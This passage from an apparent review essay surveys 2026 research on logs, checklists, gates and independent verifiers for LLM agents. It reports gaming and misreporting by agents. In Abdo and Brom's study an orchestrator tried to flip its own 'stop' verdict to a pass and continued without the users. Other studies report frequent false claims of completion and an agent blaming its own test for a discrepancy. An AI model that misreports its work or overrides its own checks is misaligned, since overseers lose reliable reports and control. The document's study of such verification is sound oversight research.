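Abdo and Brom (2026) provide more recent evidence from using such records in their own work. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* studies nine jobs in seven projects that they ran with Claude Code in September and October 2026, ranging from a numerical solver to book revisions and the paper itself. Claude Opus 5 produced nearly all of the model responses in the surviving transcripts. The agent worked from written specifications and task lists, and the user approved each stage. A lead agent, or orchestrator, passed each task to a fresh agent and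 kept a log of the results.

The task lists contained 581 planned tasks, of which 288 were marked done. Two book revisions account for 291 of the other 293, and the logs list one revision as interrupted and the other as still in progress, so the unmarked tasks do not show that agents falsely claimed to have finished them. Five of the nine jobs had every task marked done. On these figures, the lists left unfinished work visibly open, as a checklist should. Abdo and Brom took the marks from the task files without grading the work itself, so the study gives no rate of wrong marks.

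The logs are the best support here for the claim that records restore lost information. One book revision ran in eight rounds over 15 days, and a video-analysis job ran in nine rounds over six days. In three projects, the agent filled its context window and had to continue from an automatic summary, using the checkboxes, the log and the status fields to resume the work. There was no comparison without these records, so an agent might also have recovered its place from the summary and the files alone. The records could also become outdated. One log still described a round as running when it was not, and a later session to find out where the work had stopped did not correct the entry.

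A logged problem could also go unfixed. During one round of a book revision, the agents carrying out the tasks noted four times that a chapter's text did not mention two of its figures. The orchestrator copied the note into the log each time, but nobody acted on it until Abdo and Brom read the chapter themselves.

The orchestrator also had to judge whether the work had stayed within its limits. After each block of tasks, it compared the files in the project folder with an earlier inventory. If it found a change that no task had declared, it was supposed to record the change and stop the round. The logs contain 247 of these checks. The orchestrator flagged undeclared changes in 11 and stopped the round in 4.

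Most of the flagged changes were not signs of an agent exceeding its task. Six came from a cloud-sync program, and three were edits the orchestrator made outside any task, at least partly because the users asked it to. The remaining two came from a test command that rebuilt some files and a syntax check that an agent ran on its own initiative. But when Abdo and Brom read all the entries, they found other undeclared changes that the orchestrator had recorded as clean. They did not count these, because some depended on whether a change authorised by the users should be classed as undeclared.

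Abdo and Brom designed the workflow and were its only users, and they had Claude Code analyse logs that Claude Code had written. They had no comparison group, so they cannot say what the checks prevented. Individual entries can still show how the orchestrator treated its own record. In one book revision, it logged that the round should stop, then seconds later ran a script to change that verdict to a pass. The script targeted the wrong row, so the original verdict survived. Four minutes later, the orchestrator was checking the next block of the same round without having heard from the users.

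## The case that a record must be checked by something other than the agent

Abdo and Brom's orchestrator could try to overwrite its own verdict because nothing else controlled the log. An agent can also spoil a record without tampering with it. If it wrongly believes that it has entered invoice 42, it will mark the invoice as entered, and the ledger will contain the same error.

An entry based only on the agent's impression adds no evidence to that impression. Writing the impression down can preserve a sound judgment that the agent would otherwise lose, but it can also preserve a mistake. The mistake may then be harder to catch, because an agent that reads "INV-042 accepted" in a later session has not seen the work and has no reason to repeat it. On this view, an entry should count only if it is backed by evidence other than the agent's own claim, such as a receipt from the accounting system,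 a test result or an independent inspection of the finished files.

Having the agent check its own work before it writes the entry is unreliable, because agents often pass work that has failed. *RUIBench* (2026) tested coding agents that controlled robots. Claude Code claimed completion at the end of 82.1% of its failed attempts, and Codex at the end of 70.9%. A separate judge that saw only the final camera frames, which the agents had already received, caught 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. The judge of Codex's runs was Codex's own model in a fresh context, so for the false claims it caught, Codex had already received evidence of failure that its own model could read.

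*Finding the Right Fit* (2026) describes a similar problem in command-line work. It examines 45 tasks that the model Kimi K3 failed in a harness called openJuiwen. Lost information can hardly explain these failures, because the harness compressed the agent's context in only one of the 63 tasks in the set. In one group of failures, the agent claimed in every closing report that it had verified each requirement. In three of those runs, the agent noticed a discrepancy and blamed something other than its work, such as a defect in its own test. No harness in the study shows the agent the real acceptance criterion, so the agent has to invent a test and decide whether it has passed.

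### PushBench's three controllers

Cai and colleagues defined the verified count and false completion for PushBench, a benchmark with two families of tasks that tests whether agents keep working until they reach a target number. In one family, the agent searches copies of three open-source Python projects and submits the identifiers of items that fit a description, such as tests or documentation. This family has 36 tasks, nine each for targets of 10, 25, 50 and 100 items, with budgets of 30, 60, 100 and 180 steps respectively. An agent can submit several items in one step.

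The other family gives the agent a backlog of small jobs, such as checking a field in a data file or repairing a file's metadata. A job counts only after its own checking program accepts the result. The targets are 3, 5, 10 and 20 jobs, with budgets of 30, 50, 90 and 160 steps respectively, and each target has six backlogs. Cai and colleagues kept the jobs fairly easy so that a failure would more likely reflect poor persistence than a lack of skill.

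They ran the same agents under three controllers, which sit between the agent and the task:

- The standard controller carries out whatever the agent asks.
- The completion-gated controller also refuses to let the agent finish, or turn to the user, while the verified count is below the target.
- The state-tracking controller adds a record of what the agent has submitted, searched or completed, and uses that record to change what the agent does next.

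One agent, called Native, was a simple loop written for the benchmark, and the other used LangGraph, a framework for building agents. Cai and colleagues also tested two agents with general-purpose memory under the standard controller. Each cell in the table gives two success rates in per cent, for Native and then LangGraph. The memory rows instead show Letta/MemGPT and then LangGraph with added memory.

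| | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Finding items** | | | |
| Standard | 2.8 / 8.3 | 30.6 / 30.6 | 30.6 / 16.7 |
| Completion-gated | 8.3 / 2.8 | 33.3 / 38.9 | 47.2 / 22.2 |
| State-tracking | 72.2 / 72.2 | 72.2 / 72.2 | 69.4 / 77.8 |
| Standard, with memory | 0.0 / 5.6 | 44.4 / 47.2 | 72.2 / 72.2 |
| **Small jobs** | | | |
| Standard | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
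| Completion-gated | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| State-tracking | 50.0 / 50.0 | 29.2 / 29.2 | 25.0 / 25.0 |
| Standard, with memory | 20.8 / 4.2 | 50.0 / 8.3 | 45.8 / 41.7 |

State tracking raised success on both families, usually by a wide margin. With GPT-4.1 on LangGraph, it raised the success rate on search tasks by 41.7 percentage points over the standard controller (95% interval: 27.8 to 58.3). The completion gate alone added 8.3 points, with an interval that included zero.

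### Why refusing to stop did little

A gate can keep an agent working without showing it what to do. Suppose the agent with 82 verified invoices tries to finish, and the gate returns a message that 18 remain. If the agent has lost track of which invoices the accounting system accepted, it may use its remaining submissions to resend those.

Something like this happened in PushBench. Under the standard controller, GPT-5.4 on LangGraph stopped early in 58% of its search tasks. The gate prevented these early stops, but the agent solved only eight of 36 tasks, up from six. About two thirds of its submissions were duplicates without the gate, and almost three quarters were duplicates with it. The gate helped GPT-5.4 more in the Native agent, which went from 11 solved tasks to 17. That agent repeated itself much less, so it could probably make better use of the extra steps.

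On the small jobs, the agent never falsely claimed completion in a standard run without added memory, so the gate had no false claims to block. Most of these runs used up their budget, and in the rest the agent stopped early without claiming to be done. With the gate in place, every run used up its budget. GPT-5.4 had no jobs accepted in any run under either controller, so its problem was not miscounting.

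*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports a success and a failure for gates that enforce a company's rules. In one customer-service task, the user gives false information to get a cancellation that the rules forbid. Agents with a gate solved this task in 16 of 16 runs, while those without one solved it at most once. The task mostly required refusing the cancellation. In another task, the agent needed to find a different plan that complied with the rules. Instead, it kept trying actions that the gate blocked, and it failed in all five runs.

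PushBench's state-tracking controller avoids this problem by repairing the agent's actions. When the agent requests a search page it has already seen, the controller fetches the next unseen one. It removes duplicates from each submission, and if nothing is left, it can replace the submission with a new search. On the small jobs, it detects when the agent is stuck in a loop, returns it to the first unfinished job, and prompts it to run the checker after an edit.

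These repairs make it hard to say how much the record itself contributed. Cai and colleagues tested the parts separately on the search tasks, using GPT-4.1 on LangGraph. The success rate was 38.9% with the gate, and removing duplicates did not raise it. Remembering search pages raised it to 44.4%. Adding a buffer of documents that had already turned up in searches, which the controller could turn into submissions, raised it to 72.2%. The largest improvement therefore came from a component that did part of the agent's job. The experiment does not show that an accurate count made the agent a better judge of its progress.

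The memory agents' results also count against the strictest version of the view. With GPT-5.4, both memory agents solved 72.2% of the search tasks without a gate, about as many as the state-tracking agents, and they did better than state tracking on the small jobs. This doesn't show that unchecked notes work, because the agents' memories may have held the verifier's feedback: the LangGraph version stored snapshots of the task's status. But it suggests that a capable model can use a record well without a controller that enforces it.

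A better harness can also make the controller unnecessary. In a small coding version of the benchmark, the standard Native and LangGraph agents solved none of the tasks without state tracking, and 37.5% and 41.7% with it. Aider, an established coding agent, solved 91.7% of the same tasks with or without state tracking. The zero scores in PushBench therefore reflect its simple agents as much as their unverified records.

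Cai and colleagues also ran two commercial products, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4, on the larger search tasks. Each solved seven of nine tasks with a target of 50 but three of nine with a target of 100. Both could check the verified count at any time and were instructed to continue until it reached the target. Adding instructions to keep a checklist of accepted items, rejected items, pages searched and the number remaining did not change the number of tasks solved. Both models are now out of date, and nine tasks per condition is a small sample, but the result suggests that a correct count is not always enough by itself.

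### Testing the claim of completion directly

PushBench mostly measures whether agents finish, so it provides little evidence of how often a false claim gets through. In *When May an Agent Stop?*, Liu (2026) tested this separately, using synthetic tasks such as looking up a value or adding up figures for a given period. For each task, Liu prepared a correctly finished run and eight versions with a planted fault. In one version, a required answer was missing. In another, a value had been changed after the agent retrieved it, and in a third, the cited evidence was about the wrong entity.

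Under Liu's rule, an agent may finish only by submitting a certificate that links each required answer to receipts in the log of tool results. A program then checks that the receipts exist, that the calls succeeded, and that they concern the right entity and dates. It also recalculates the answer from the receipts and compares the result with the agent's answer. If any check fails, the program returns the reason and the agent has to continue.

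The agent's self-check accepted 252 of 288 faulty runs, the same number as a rule that accepted any completion signal, so it added nothing. The certificate program accepted none of the faulty runs and all 36 correct ones. A language model that read the whole log accepted only 56 faulty runs, but it also rejected half of the correct ones.

This test favors the program, because Liu chose faults that match known requirements for completion. Removing individual checks shows how directly the faults correspond to them. Without the check that every required answer is present, the program accepted all 36 runs with a missing answer, and without the recalculation it accepted all 36 with an altered value. Without the check on entities and dates, it let through 12 of 36 faulty runs. Removing either of two other checks made no difference, because the remaining checks caught the same faults.

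Liu then let agents continue from unfinished work. When the program controlled stopping, none of 66 runs ended early on an unsupported answer, compared with 40 of 66 under a controller modelled on an existing system. As in PushBench, blocking these endings did not produce many more properly supported completions. Counting runs that started from finished work as well, there were 97 in 132 runs with the program and 92 with the controller. But the claim "complete" became much more reliable, which helps a person decide whether to check the work.

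### How other systems admit an entry

Three other systems from 2026 apply the same principle to records that change throughout a job. They differ in what they accept as evidence, and none of their evaluations fully isolates the effect of checking.

*LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among three agents. A manager keeps the record and sets one subtask at a time. An executor carries out the subtask in a fresh context and writes a report, which cannot change the record. An auditor with read-only access then inspects the files, applications or screens. It can use the executor's report to learn where to look, but must base its verdict on what it observes. The manager marks an item complete only after a clean audit, and an audit does not count towards completion if the auditor altered the work while inspecting it.

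In one job, the executor was supposed to save screenshots of several views of a workflow program, but it saved one view under the name of another. A checklist item such as "save the timeline screenshot" would have looked complete because a file with the right name existed. The auditor opened the screenshot and rejected it, and the manager assigned a new subtask to capture the right view.

On WeaveBench, a set of 114 tasks that combine desktop applications with the command line, this arrangement raised the pass rate of the model Qwen 3.7-Plus from 51.8% to 80.7%. Claude Code carried out the work in both cases. But the full system also plans subtasks, gives the executor a fresh context each time and allows up to 25 rounds, and it used 2.3 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes). Ma and colleagues did not test it without the auditor, so the 29-point gain can be attributed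 only to the system as a whole.

In per-task results for 34 desktop tasks with Claude Opus 4.7, full successes rose from seven to 12, though the system could use the command line and the baseline could not. An average gain can hide new failures. The system did not fully solve three of the seven tasks that the baseline had solved, and it scored zero on two of those.

*StructAgent* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats every statement of progress as a proposal. It divides a job into milestones, each marked pending, verified or invalidated, and only a verifier can change that status. The verifier can read a file, check the cells of a spreadsheet, look up the browser's current address or run a harmless command. When the planning agent declares the whole job done, a separate auditor reviews the evidence without seeing the plan or the reasoning behind it.

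In one task, the agent had to fill 21 cells with the host cities of three machine-learning conferences for each year from 2013 to 2019. It claimed to be done after filling eight. The auditor rejected the claim, and the agent then completed all 21. A single model working without this system left most of the cells blank and pasted a search query into one.

The case shows a gate working as intended, but Wu and colleagues did not measure how much the gate improves results across tasks. With the model Qwen3.5-27B, StructAgent solved 62.2% of a standard set of desktop tasks, while the model alone solved 31.6%. Agent S3, a rival system that does not reserve progress updates for a verifier, solved 60.2% with the same model. Most of the improvement over the model alone is therefore possible without StructAgent's gate.

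They did test the verifier by itself, on 354 finished runs. It recognised 81% of the runs that had actually succeeded, against 67% for a verifier that looked only at screenshots. Its F1 score, a summary measure of accuracy, was 0.76, against 0.70 for the screenshot verifier. These figures imply that about 72% of the runs it accepted were true successes, roughly the same as for the screenshot verifier, and that more than a quarter were not. Checking files and application data therefore helped mainly by reducing how many successful runs were wrongly rejected.

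*LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rule for customer-service agents. Its ledger stores only what tools return when the agent looks something up. If the agent issues a refund, the ledger does not change until the agent reads the order again. This prevents the agent from recording an intended result as an actual one. Before any action that changes data, a program also checks the action against the ledger and the company's rules. In one run, the agent tried to send a refund to a customer's credit card, but the ledger showed that the customer had paid with a gift card. The program blocked the refund and returned the reason, and the agent then sent the money to the gift card.

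LedgerAgent raised the average success of three open-weight models across four kinds of service by 3.4 to 7.3 points. The share of tasks solved in all four attempts rose more, by 5.6 to 8.3 points. Telehealth comes closest to testing the ledger alone, because it is the only area where the system ran without rule checks. Single-attempt success rose by 7.5 to 10 points there, but on only 20 tasks. In telecom, single-attempt success fell for all three models, with Kimi K2.5 dropping from 90.8% to 76.5%. Telecom users can change the data themselves, which might leave the ledger out of date, but Uddin and colleagues do not establish this as the cause.

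Their analysis of the remaining failures suggests that such a ledger should list requirements as well as facts. In 70.3% of those failures, the agent had omitted a required action, often by giving up or passing the customer to a human. A store of tool results can show that an order is still unreturned, but it has no entry for the return that the agent was supposed to make.

LedgerAgent also records whatever a successful lookup returns, even if the result does not answer the question. *Omni-Decision* (2026) describes a stricter rule, in which a separate critic first judges whether a tool's result is sufficient, and a single component with fixed rules then writes it to the ledger. This can keep out irrelevant evidence, but it depends on the critic's judgment.

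### What a verifier costs and what it misses

Someone has to supply the check, although in mathematics a suitable tool may already exist, such as the Lean compiler that *MechMath Agent Team* uses to check formal proofs. In other fields, creating a check can take considerable work. LedgerAgent's developers wrote 28 rules by hand for three kinds of service, and Liu's program needs a trusted list of the answers required for each task. PushBench's controllers need feedback on every item during the run, so open-ended goals need a different kind of evaluator.

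Checking also uses time and computing power. LongHorizon-Harness's auditor used 19% to 38% of the system's tokens, depending on the benchmark. Liu's program added almost one decision and about 4,700 tokens per run. This overhead is easier to justify for a payment than for a draft that someone will read anyway.

A more serious limitation is that a verifier can catch only the errors it is able to check for. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) introduces a gate for desktop tasks that receives the user's instruction, but not the agent's account of its work, and inspects the saved files and application data. In one task it found that only eight of 14 events were in the calendar, although the downloads folder held a complete copy. But the gate passed 68 of the 76 imperfect results that reached it. It was good at detecting missing or unsaved work, but most of the errors were wrong values,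 and it could not work out the correct ones independently.

Even a correct check can miss a failure if it covers only part of the task. When *RUIBench* added reports of failed robot actions, the share of failed attempts that ended in a claim of completion fell only from 87.5% to 81.2%. The agent could complete each movement and still not achieve the goal. In the invoice job, a receipt proves that the accounting system accepted an invoice, but not that the agent typed the right amount.

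A verifier's mistakes can also do more damage than the agent's own, because the rest of the system treats its verdict as final. Ma and colleagues warn that if their system misreads what a task requires, the result can be "a confidently verified wrong answer". They saw lower scores in areas such as data science and video processing, where success could depend on thresholds or conventions hidden from the auditor. The experiments in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* also showed that enforcing a record hurts when the gate's judgment is wrong. An agent can ignore a bad entry in an unchecked checklist, but a faulty gate can stop it from doing the right thing.

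## The case that capable models need little bookkeeping

Writing, updating and rereading even an accurate record takes tokens that the agent could have used for the task. According to the third position, capable models no longer benefit enough from records to justify this.

### Why the need might fade

An engineer at Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that every component of a harness "encodes an assumption about what the model can't do on its own". For example, developers add a checklist on the assumption that the model would otherwise lose track of the steps, or a rule to build one feature at a time on the assumption that it would otherwise attempt too much. If a newer model doesn't have the weakness, the component corrects nothing, but the agent still has to maintain it.

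That upkeep can take up a large share of an agent's actions. In *Transcribed Webinar on Context Engineering By YiChao (Peak) Ji From Manus*, from October 2025, Ji, a co-founder of the agent company Manus, estimates that updating a to-do list took up about a third of the actions in some early tasks. He says that the list produced good results but wasted tokens, and that the product's biggest improvements all came from simplifying the product. Manus still keeps a plan, but a separate planning agent now maintains it instead of the working agent.

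A list can also make an agent less flexible. According to *Lessons from Building Claude Code* (2026), by an engineer on the product's team, Claude Code used to remind the agent of its goal every five turns. Later models didn't need the reminders, which led Claude to stick to the list when it should have revised it. The team replaced the list with a tool that lets several agents share and edit tasks. In August 2026 Claude Code stopped offering either tool by default on Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models, according to Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.233 Major Update* (2026). Anthropic now advises developers to turn the tools back on only if their software reads the list, for example to show a user how far the agent has got. Anthropic gives no figures on how well the newer models keep track of their work without a list.

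Some research is consistent with this view. *HarnessX* (2026) reports that improving the harness helped weaker, smaller models most. *Structurally Aligned Subtask-Level Memory for Software Engineering Agents* (2026) reports that making Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, work through fixed stages improved its results on SWE-bench Verified by only 1.0%. Neither result isolates the effect of keeping a record, but two other experiments test it more directly.

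### A to-do list that lowered the success rate

*CP-Agent* (Szeider, 2025) tests an optional to-do list in an agent that turns descriptions of puzzles and scheduling problems into constraint programs. A constraint program states the conditions a solution must meet, and a solver searches for one. The agent can run code, read the solver's output and save the finished program. With the list, it can also record tasks with a status and a priority, and mark one task at a time as in progress.

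Szeider used the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 for this test because the agent's usual model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had solved all 101 problems in the benchmark, leaving no room for improvement. Haiku attempted 20 easy and 20 hard problems, three times each with the list and three times without.

On the easy problems, the list raised the number of successful runs from 59 to 60 out of 60. Average token use rose by 191%, from about 15,000 to 44,000, and the runs took about twice as long. On the hard problems, successful runs fell from 52 to 45 out of 60.

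The net loss of seven runs includes some gains. Haiku gained four successes across three problems that it had failed in all or most of its runs. Three other problems each went from three successes to none, and two more each lost one. Szeider suggests that keeping the list distracted the agent in some cases and gave it useful structure in others.

One of the three total failures was on a basketball schedule with many interacting conditions. Haiku succeeded every time without the list, using an average of 752,000 tokens, but failed every time with it, using 181,000. The agent could have ticked off its tasks and wrongly concluded that it had finished, but the results don't include what it claimed. In the other two total failures, Haiku used more tokens with the list than without it, so early stopping is a less likely explanation there.

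Luck may also partly explain Haiku's three successes without the list. In Szeider's separate comparison of six models, Haiku solved the basketball problem in only one of three runs.

The experiment is good evidence that a list can be a burden when the agent has no memory problem. CP-Agent never compacts its history, so its context still contained everything it had done. The experiment is weaker evidence that the need for a list fades as models improve, because it tested the list on only one model. If smaller models depend on lists, Haiku should have been among the models that benefited.

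### The same plan in weaker and stronger models

*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared models of different strength: three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3, with 30, 120 and 550 billion parameters, and Mistral-Medium-3.5, with 128 billion. Each model attempted the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified once with a plan and once without.

The plan was a checklist that the agent kept itself. For any task of about three steps or more, the agent had to write the list before doing anything else, keep exactly one item in progress, and mark each item completed as soon as it was done. The harness showed the agent the current list before every turn but did not check the marks. In the other condition, Fan and colleagues removed the list, the instructions and the reminders.

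| | Success without / with plan | Cost per task without / with plan | Median turns without / with plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6% / 25.2% | $0.02 / $0.09 | 5 / 40 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6% / 44.0% | $0.25 / $0.34 | 27 / 33 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8% / 65.8% | $3.31 / $2.33 | 108 / 74 |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 69.0% / 68.6% | $4.65 / $3.14 | 68 / 53 |

Only the smallest model's change in success was statistically significant. The two strongest models lost 2.0 and 0.4 points, which could easily be chance, while their costs fell by 30% and 32%. Fan and colleagues did not test the changes in cost for significance. They repeated the comparison on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, where planning did not significantly affect any model's success.

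For the smallest model, the plan reduced early stopping. Without it, 68.6% of runs ended before the agent had edited any code, mostly while it was still looking for where to make the change. With the plan, only 27.8% ended without an edit. But the share of runs that made an edit and still failed rose from 18% to 47%. If the agent reported success in many of those runs, the plan increased false completions as well as real ones.

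The middle model doesn't fit a smooth progression from help to hindrance. With the plan, it more often stopped without making an edit, and its costs rose by about a third. None of the four models is among the strongest available today, so applying the result to the strongest models means extending a trend that is uneven even within this study.

The two strongest models used fewer tokens with bookkeeping, which complicates the argument that it wastes them. *RigorBench* (2026) also found that making coding agents plan first reduced average token use from about 42,500 to 37,400 per task. A list may be mostly overhead on a short puzzle, as in CP-Agent, but reduce total token use on a longer job by preventing unnecessary work.

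### Better stopping or false confidence

To find out where the savings came from, Fan and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label the purpose of each turn, such as finding the relevant code, fixing it or running tests. For the two strongest models, most of the savings came from checking less after an edit. They interpret this to mean that a plan helped the agents stop when the work was finished, while agents without one kept testing.

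The plan may instead have made the agents confident too soon. Suppose an agent lists "fix the parser" and "run the tests", runs one narrow test, and marks both items complete. It then stops because nothing on the list remains to be done, although a broader test would have exposed a fault. Only the agent decides whether an item is complete, and agents tend to be too lenient with patches that look finished.

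The success rates support the first reading. If the missing checks had been catching many faults that the agents could fix, more runs should have ended with a bad patch. But the share of runs that edited the code and failed rose by only one percentage point for each model, from 30.8% to 31.8% for Nemotron 550B and from 29.2% to 30.2% for Mistral.

Fan and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 identify the earliest stage at which each failed run went wrong. Verification accounted for 8.1% of Nemotron 550B's failures without the plan and 7.0% with it, and for 5.9% and 7.1% of Mistral's. These small changes are consistent with skipped checks having done no harm, but they don't establish it, because a faulty patch that one more test would have caught is counted under the earlier patch stage. Patch failures made up a larger share with the plan, rising from 57.5% to 64.9% for Nemotron 550B and from 56.2%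 to 60.3% for Mistral. False confidence would produce such a rise, but chance could also explain it.

Both readings could also be partly right, because a check has two uses. It can lead the agent to repair a fault, which raises the success rate. It can also reveal a fault the agent cannot repair, which gives it a reason to report failure. If most of the checks the plan removed were of the second kind, the agent would succeed as often and cost less to run, but its claims would become less reliable.

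The simplest way to separate the readings is to compare each run's closing message with the hidden test results and count how many runs falsely claim completion with and without the plan. A more detailed test would score the code after every edit. It would show how often later checking turned a failing patch into a passing one in runs without a plan, and how often the agent stopped at a faulty patch it might have gone on to fix in runs with one.

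Researchers could also make the agents with a plan keep checking for as long as the agents without one. If the extra checks neither led to repaired patches nor changed the agents' reports, the plan had helped them judge when to stop. If the agents found faults in work they had already marked complete, the plan had made them overconfident.

### What developers removed and what they kept

Anthropic's account from March 2026 shows a similar change in a working harness. The first version used Claude Opus 4.5 and had three agents. A planner turned a short request into a full specification, a generator built the application, and an evaluator tested it. The generator worked in sprints, one feature at a time. Before each sprint, the generator and evaluator agreed on what would count as done. The evaluator then clicked through the running application and could fail the sprint. The plan for one game-making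 program had 16 features in ten sprints, and a single sprint had 27 criteria.

The engineer first tried to simplify the harness by cutting many parts at once. The result did not match the original, and the engineer could not easily tell which parts had mattered, so he or she then removed one part at a time. By then Anthropic had released Opus 4.6, which it described as better at planning, long tasks and finding its own mistakes.

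With Opus 4.6, the engineer removed the sprints and moved the evaluation to the end of the run. When asked for a music production program, the generator worked coherently for more than two hours without sprints. The engineer kept the planner because, without it, the generator started building immediately and produced an application with fewer features. The engineer also kept the evaluator, which found serious gaps in the music program. Users could not drag clips along the timeline, and the record button switched on and off without capturing any sound.

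The newer model therefore did not need its work divided into small, separately checked pieces. It still benefited from a written standard at the start and an outside check at the end. This supports the third position on tracking progress but the second on judging completion. The evidence is one engineer's experience with a few applications, and it does not include success rates for versions with and without each part.

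The same engineer concludes that an evaluator is unnecessary for tasks the model handles reliably alone, but worth the expense for harder ones. A developer who follows this advice has to know which tasks the model handles reliably. That judgment should rest on past results rather than the agent's own estimate, because overconfidence tends to be greatest on work near the limit of the agent's ability.

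*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison. Agents had 24 hours for each of 30 machine-learning competitions, with the same models and hardware throughout. One agent, Malena, worked in a single long session with a few tools. The others used four elaborate harnesses that searched for solutions using trees of candidates or teams of agents. With the model GLM 5.2, Malena won a medal in 62.5% of competitions, compared with 47.1% for the best of the other harnesses. None of the four significantly outperformed Malena with any of the stronger models. With the smaller Gemma 4 31B, one of them had a higher average, though the difference may be due to chance.

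Malena does use records. Its harness keeps a registry of submissions, reports the remaining time through a tool, and prompts the agent to continue whenever it ends a turn. These require little work from the agent because software does most of the bookkeeping. The long session is expensive, though, because the model has to reprocess its growing history at every turn. With GLM 5.2, the estimated token cost was $12.12 per run, compared with $1.95 for a harness that regularly starts fresh sessions. Renting the hardware cost more than either amount.

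This study also comes closer than the others to measuring self-assessment. Malena can make many submissions without seeing their official scores, so the final choice depends on scores that the agent calculates itself. Brilliantov and colleagues found that the chosen submission ranked 1.9 percentile points lower among human competitors than the agent's best one. The gap was 6.8 points when the harness chose from a series of independent attempts. The researchers suggest that a single session does better because it reuses the same scoring procedure, which makes its scores comparable. The simpler design therefore judged better on this measure, but the gap shows only how well an agent ranks its own submissions, and an agent that ranks them perfectly could still overrate them all.

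### Tracking the work and judging it

Most of these results are about success and cost, so they can't show that capable models judge themselves correctly without a record. A model can keep track of its work and still misjudge it, as the models in EmbodiedMonitor did. In *RigorBench*, agents often failed to decline impossible tasks.

Most of the tasks also fit into one session, so they rarely test whether a record is useful as memory. Sonnet 4.5 used an average of only 37,000 input tokens per CP-Agent problem. Fan and colleagues ran their planning comparison with a context window of 128,000 tokens. At that size, only about 9% of SWE-bench runs overflowed the window, even when the harness did nothing to shorten the history.

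When Fan and colleagues cut the context window to 32,000 tokens, 79% of those runs overflowed. Removing or summarising old material then raised success by an average of 35.7 points, compared with 2.7 points at the larger size. The two strongest models gained the most, since they could have solved many of the tasks with more room. The models almost never used a separate tool for retrieving the removed material, but they clearly needed some way to continue after the window filled.

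A distinction in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) accounts for much of this. Components that make up for a model's weaknesses tend to become unnecessary as models improve, but those that manage context or separate roles don't obviously depend on the model's strength, and a task longer than the context window will always need some harness. For example, Abdo and Brom's agent ran mostly on Claude Opus 5, one of the models that no longer get Claude Code's list by default, but it still relied on its task files and logs once its context had filled up.

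## Does an accurate record change what the agent does?

A record that fails to help may be wrong, or the agent may ignore it. The experiments so far can't separate these cases, because PushBench's controller tracked the agent's actions but also repaired them, and the agent in the planning ablation wrote its own list. Zhang and colleagues tested what an agent does with a correct record. They kept the task and model the same and varied only how strongly the record acted on the agent.

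### One project, four uses of the record

Each run is a scripted conversation of 44 turns about a procurement project. The agent receives a brief that lists 5 to 18 steps and their prerequisites. The user then asks for steps out of order and, partway through, cancels one step and changes the prerequisites of others. Some messages are traps in which the user asks for steps whose prerequisites are unfinished, mentions finished steps again, or asks about the cancelled one. Once per run, the user explicitly orders the agent to redo a finished step, and the agent should comply.

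At any moment, each step $v$ has one status, which is the first of these that applies:

$$\text{status}(v)=\begin{cases}\text{cancelled} & \text{if the user has cancelled } v\\ \text{done} & \text{if a valid receipt for } v \text{ exists}\\ \text{blocked} & \text{if a prerequisite of } v \text{ is not done}\\ \text{to do} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The receipt is the agent's booking line, which must include the new work-order number that comes with each request. There were four conditions:

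- With the transcript only, the agent has the brief and the conversation and must work out each step's status for itself.
- With the checklist, the harness adds an accurate list of every step's status to each user message.
- With the instruction, a separate module works out which step the user means, looks up its status and adds a line telling the agent what to do, such as not to redo a finished step. The agent can disobey.
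- With the gate, the agent gets the same instruction, and the module also refuses any booking of a step that is cancelled, blocked, or done without an order to redo it.

The checklist comes from the test's answer key. The instruction and the gate rely on a module that builds its record by having the agent's model read the brief, so that record can contain mistakes.

A run succeeds only if the agent makes no booking errors in the whole conversation. On ten-step projects, the main model, working from the transcript alone, handled 91% of scored turns correctly, but only 38% of its runs succeeded.

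### A finished step, booked twice

In one run, the agent obtained an insurance certificate for a delivery on turn 15 and booked the step. On turn 20, the user asked it to sort out the delivery insurance and gave a new work-order number, but did not tell it to redo the step. Under the brief, each step happens only once, so the agent should have confirmed the earlier booking and done nothing else.

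With only the transcript, the agent booked the step again. With the checklist, it wrote "already marked DONE in the checklist, but we proceed" and booked the step again. With the instruction, it pointed to the earlier work order and booked nothing. It did the same with the gate, so the gate had no booking to block.

To find out why agents repeat steps, Zhang and colleagues replayed 248 moments when this happened in the transcript-only runs, changing one thing at a time. The agent repeated the finished step in 21% of replies. Adding the checklist to the user's message cut this to 10%, and adding the instruction cut it to 1%. Putting the checklist in the system prompt, the standing text at the top of the conversation, made no difference.

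In most of the repeats, the agent never mentioned in its reply that the step was done. It checked that the prerequisites were complete and went ahead, treating a new request as a new order. Records are usually meant to catch misjudgments about whether a step is finished, but here the agent had not considered the question, and an accurate list is of limited use if the agent doesn't consult it.

### Shown, instructed or refused

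The table gives the share of runs without an error, first for 10-step and then for 15-step projects. Each figure is based on 128 runs.

| | Qwen3-235B, no reasoning | Qwen3-235B, reasoning | Qwen3.6-35B, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 38% / 50% | 80% / 63% | 25% / 32% |
| Checklist | 55% / 59% | 80% / 88% | 32% / 36% |
| Instruction | 84% / 87% | 88% / 95% | 68% / 75% |
| Gate | 98% / 98% | 95% / 93% | 98% / 97% |

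"Reasoning" means the model thinks at length before each reply. Without reasoning, the checklist helped Qwen3-235B on ten-step projects, but its other gains could be due to chance. Telling the models what the record implied for the current request helped both much more than showing them the record.

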